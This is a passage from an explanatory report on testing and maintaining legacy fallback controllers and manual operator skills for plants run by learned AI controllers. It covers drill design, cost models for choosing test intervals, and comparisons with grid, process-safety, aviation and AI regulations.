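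They can also test each trigger individually. Unplugging the learned controller's network link tests the lost-communication trigger, and feeding in a false high reading tests the limit trigger. These tests need the same care as any live test, since a working trigger will switch the plant to the backup.

A drill can turn into a real incident, especially if something else breaks while it is running, so at least one person in the control room should know about the drill and be able to stop it immediately. If a plant is unstable without active control, drills that freeze the controller's outputs should be run only in a simulator. Drills should vary so that crews don't rehearse only a few familiar failures. Too many drills could lead crews to assume that a real failure is another exercise.

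| Method | Calculations | Valves and machines | Transfer | Trigger | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Simulator test | Yes | No | In part | In part | In part |
| Scheduled period | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In part |
| Unannounced live drill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it starts with a fault | Yes |

### Updating the backup when the plant changes

It is usually cheaper to keep a backup matched to the plant than to discover through tests that it no longer fits. Most process plants already require an engineer to review a modification before anyone makes it. The engineer could also check whether the change affects the legacy controller's rules, the fallback trigger, the takeover procedure, or the simulator. Replacing a 2,000 kW chiller with a 1,600 kW one, for example, would probably affect all four.

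Somebody should also run the backup briefly after any change to the software or instruments it depends on. Faults introduced by the change are then found within hours instead of at the next scheduled test. The person who approves the change has a reason to skip this step, because the learned controller may be running well by then.

### What the tests cost

Suppose a learned controller uses 13% less energy than the SOO, as at the better of the two Trane sites. If the SOO runs the plant for one day a month, the owner gives up that saving on 12 days out of 365:

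13 × 12/365 ≈ 0.43 percentage points

The test days reduce the learned controller's yearly saving from 13% to about 12.6%. For a plant that would spend $1 million a year on energy under the SOO, that means losing about $4,300 of a $130,000 saving.

That money also buys the owner an up-to-date measurement of what the learned controller saves. Without any days on the SOO, a 13% saving measured in the first year may still appear in reports in the sixth, when the plant has changed and nobody knows the real figure. Twelve days a year give a fairly rough comparison, since weather and occupancy vary, but it is much better than none.

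Keeping operators in practice costs more. If a crew at Yokkaichi ran the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, the plant would lose about 0.44 percentage points of its 40% steam saving (40 × 96/8,760), assuming the operators did as well as before the project. With four crews taking turns, each would practise only once every four months. If every crew practised monthly, the plant would lose about 1.75 points, plus any product that went out of specification.

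The lost savings may still be the smaller part of the cost. Tests take staff time, and a transfer can upset the plant if a valve sticks or a chiller fails to start. If one test in 200 causes an upset costing $200,000, upsets cost an average of $1,000 per test, nearly three times the $360 in lost energy savings.

### Choosing a test interval

Infrequent tests leave hidden faults in place for longer, while frequent tests cost more and create more opportunities for an upset. The formula for average unavailability, λT/2, makes it possible to put both effects into one sum:

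yearly cost = c/T + d × L × λT/2

Here T is the time between tests in years, c is the cost of one test, d is how many times a year the plant needs its fallback, L is the extra loss if the fallback then fails, and λ is the rate of hidden failures. The total is lowest when

T = √( 2c / (d × L × λ) )

Suppose a plant needs its fallback once every five years (d = 0.2), a failed fallback costs $2 million, and hidden failures occur 0.1 times a year. Each test costs $2,000: $360 in lost savings, $640 in staff time and $1,000 for the risk of an upset. The best interval between tests is √(4,000/40,000) ≈ 0.32 years, or just under four months.

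| Time between tests | Cost of tests per year | Expected loss from failed fallbacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $24,000 | $1,700 | $25,700 |
| 3 months | $8,000 | $5,000 | $13,000 |
| 4 months | $6,000 | $6,700 | $12,700 |
| 6 months | $4,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| 1 year | $2,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |

All the inputs are invented, and a real owner would have to guess several of them, but the answer isn't very sensitive to them. Any interval from three to six months costs about the same. The best interval would be about two months if the failure rate were three times as high, and about six and a half months if it were a third as high.

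Monthly tests look excessive in this example because of the staff time and the risk of an upset. If lost savings were the only cost, the best interval would be about seven weeks. An owner who wants to test more often should therefore make the test safer, for instance by fixing the bumps in the transfer, before worrying about lost energy savings.

The formula has the same limits as λT/2, and it applies to equipment, not people. If a plant with four crews runs a live test every four months and rotates the crews, each crew gets a turn once every 16 months. That gap may be tolerable for veterans, but it is more than twice the six and a half months that Tatel gives for losing half of a newly trained skill.

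A reasonable programme for a cooling plant might therefore combine continuous parallel running, one day of live fallback control each quarter, with one of those days in hot weather, and a short test after every relevant change. Each crew would also need a simulator session every few months. The plant should keep records by person, because some operators may never have been on shift for a test, even if every test succeeded.

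### What grid operators must test

The closest thing to a legal duty to test a fallback is a North American grid standard, NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008-2). It applies when an organisation that runs part of the grid loses the use of its main control centre. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, still listed this version among its approved standards in 2025.

NERC requires each organisation to test its backup plan every year. The test must measure how long the transition takes and then run the backup for at least two continuous hours. NERC treats a test of less than half an hour as seriously as no test at all. The plan must keep the transition to two hours or less, name who has authority to start it, and specify what operators do in the meantime.

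Several of these requirements would transfer well to a learned controller, particularly the measurement of the transition and the named authority. NERC also limits planned outages of either centre to two weeks unless a third is standing by. An owner could set a similar limit on how long a plant may run on its learned controller while the legacy controller is broken.

The rule is weaker on updates, because it gives organisations 60 days to revise the plan after any part of it changes. If a control centre made five such changes a year, at least 60 days apart, and took the full 60 days each time, its written plan could be out of date for 300 days a year without breaking the rule.

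Organisations must also keep the backup consistent with the main centre, which is in some tension with the requirement that neither depend on the other. The simplest way to keep them consistent is to install the same software in both, and separate copies at separate sites would presumably count as independent. If that software included a faulty learned tool, operators could move to the backup centre and meet the same fault there. The yearly test would not measure how well they work without the tool.

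The rules for operators' skills are looser. Under NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, standard PER-005-2, organisations must verify at least once that each operator can perform every reliability-related task assigned to them. They must check again within six months if a task changes or they add a new one. An operator whose tasks stay the same could therefore pass once and never be checked again under this standard, even if their skills fade. Organisations responsible for the most critical limits on the grid must also provide emergency training on a simulator or something similar, but NERC sets no hours or interval for it.

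An earlier version of the standard required at least 32 hours of emergency training every 12 months. According to FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014), NERC dropped this minimum because a fixed number ignored differences between organisations and didn't fit a systematic approach to training. This is a fair argument, because 32 hours of the wrong exercises would do little good. But a fixed minimum makes training harder to cut quietly when money is short, and training for operators whose tools rarely fail is an obvious thing to cut.

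NERC also chose not to extend the standard to the staff who support the control room's software. By May 2013 it had found only two events that involved both a loss of that software and a lack of training. FERC accepted the decision but told NERC to reconsider it if later events suggested that the standard should cover these staff. Learned tools make the software more important and harder to diagnose, so the decision seems worth revisiting without waiting for such events.

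### Proof tests in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries have long tested equipment that rarely has to act. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, requires owners to follow a written procedure to proof-test each safety function in full, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. The standard sets no universal test interval, so owners calculate one from the reliability they need and the failure rates they expect, then review it as test results come in.

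These duties cover interlocks and other safety functions, so they usually don't extend to a legacy controller used to keep the plant producing. A plant can therefore test its emergency shutdown valve every year and never test the controller that might have made a shutdown unnecessary. The owner could use the same method for both by writing down what the fallback has to achieve, testing it from sensor to valve, and recording what failed.

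### Hand-flying rules for pilots

Aviation uses both simulators and ordinary flights to maintain manual flying skills. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), US airline pilots must repeat a set of manoeuvres in a full flight simulator at least once every 24 calendar months. These include slow flight, hand-flown departures and arrivals, recovery from a full stall, and hand flying without reliable airspeed readings, the fault that the Air France 447 crew faced. Pilots must repeat recovery from a bounced landing every 36 months. The current online text, eCFR, keeps the 24-month interval.

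The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for pilots to fly by hand on normal flights, and holds every pilot responsible for being fully capable of doing so. The FAA lists this circular as active, but it isn't binding. According to a pilots' forum post that quotes the circular (bLizZuE, *AC 120-123*), pilots should periodically fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and should practise with different parts of the automation switched off. Practising with partial automation would address a weakness Casner found in pilots, who did worse with part of the automation than with none.

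Process plants could borrow this division of labour, with operators practising the dangerous cases on a simulator and running the real plant by hand when conditions are easy. The intervals are harder to copy, because two years between simulator sessions may be enough for a pilot who takes off and lands every week, but an operator at a plant like Yokkaichi may have no comparable practice in between.

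### Rules written for AI

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners published the guidance that deals most directly with fallbacks for AI. It recommends defining a known good state so that staff can tell when to restore a system from backup. As described earlier, it also advises reverting to traditional automation or manual control when needed, setting thresholds for doing so, and guarding against skill erosion.

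The guidance is voluntary and sets no interval for drills. It gives advice on testing the AI system but nothing comparable for the older automation that is supposed to take over from it. An owner could follow that advice closely, validate the learned controller every month and still leave the legacy controller untested for years. CISA and its partners also say that keeping a person in the decision helps maintain human training. That is probably too optimistic for operators who mostly approve good recommendations.

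The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it covers only some of these systems. Its duties for "high-risk" AI apply, among other uses, to safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A controller that only saves energy in an office building is probably outside this group. A learned controller in a chemical plant could come under a separate category for products such as machinery if it serves a safety function.

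Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also help those people stay aware of the tendency to trust automatic outputs too much. Under Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, developers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, but they don't have to. Neither article sets an interval for testing a backup or practising manual control.

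These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, owners who install a learned controller will have to decide for themselves how often to test its fallback.

### Whether to retire the legacy controller

An owner who does not intend to test the old controller has a good case for removing it. Keeping it means paying for software licences, spare parts and engineers' time, and having it may encourage the owner to take risks they would otherwise avoid, such as running the plant with fewer operators or one fewer chiller.

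An untested backup can be worse than none. In the earlier illustration, a backup left untested for four years has about a one in three chance of being broken. Most switches to the backup may also be false alarms, as in the earlier example of a trigger that was usually wrong. An automatic trigger could then switch a healthy plant from a working learned controller to broken backup rules.

The main reason to keep the old controller is its independence from the learned one. A learned controller may fail because of its training data, its model or a bad update, none of which aff

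ects the old rules. The two may share sensors and a building management system, which limits the benefit, but often no other fallback differs as much from the learned controller. The old rules also provide a reference for comparison, as they did when the Trane team traced its faulty limits and sensors.

The one in three figure also supports this side, because a backup with a two in three chance of working is much better than nothing once the learned controller has really failed. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how the plant uses the backup. An old controller in unknown condition is a poor automatic response to every alarm, but it may still be worth keeping as a last resort that an operator selects after checking that the learned controller is at fault. The owner should not count it as protection when deciding how many people or machines the plant can do without.

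Before retiring a fallback controller, the owner needs a replacement. Where stopping is cheap, a safe stop is the simplest choice because nobody has to keep a second controller in tune, though the equipment that carries out the stop still needs proof tests. Stopping also makes false alarms much more expensive. The trigger in the earlier example would cause about 105 unnecessary fallbacks a year. These waste some energy when the fallback is an SOO, but 105 shutdowns a year would make the plant useless, so the owner would first need a much more accurate trigger.

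A second learned controller, such as the earlier model at Yokkaichi, keeps most of the savings and needs no manual skill, but the same fault may disable both controllers. Using different training data and sensors for the second would reduce that risk, though both can still fail in conditions that neither has encountered. The owner would also have two systems that are hard to inspect.

A simpler new controller is probably the best replacement for the old SOO at many cooling plants. It could use cautious fixed setpoints, run one more chiller than the load seems to require, and read only a few sensors, ideally its own. An engineer can check ten rules after a plant change much more easily than two hundred. But the simpler controller would use more energy. If it used 20% more than the old SOO, a monthly test day would reduce savings by about 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.43, although quarterly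 tests would reduce them by only about 0.36.

A new controller also lacks the old one's main advantage, years of running the real plant. The owner could partly make up for this by keeping the old controller for a full year while testing the new one in summer and winter.

Yokkaichi may not have this option, because conventional automation had already failed there. To retire the fallback, the company would have to stop training people to run the column by hand and accept that a failed sensor or computer could cause a shutdown. Software is easy to archive in case it is needed again, but once the last operators who ran the column by hand have left, the company would have to relearn the job from old records and a simulator.
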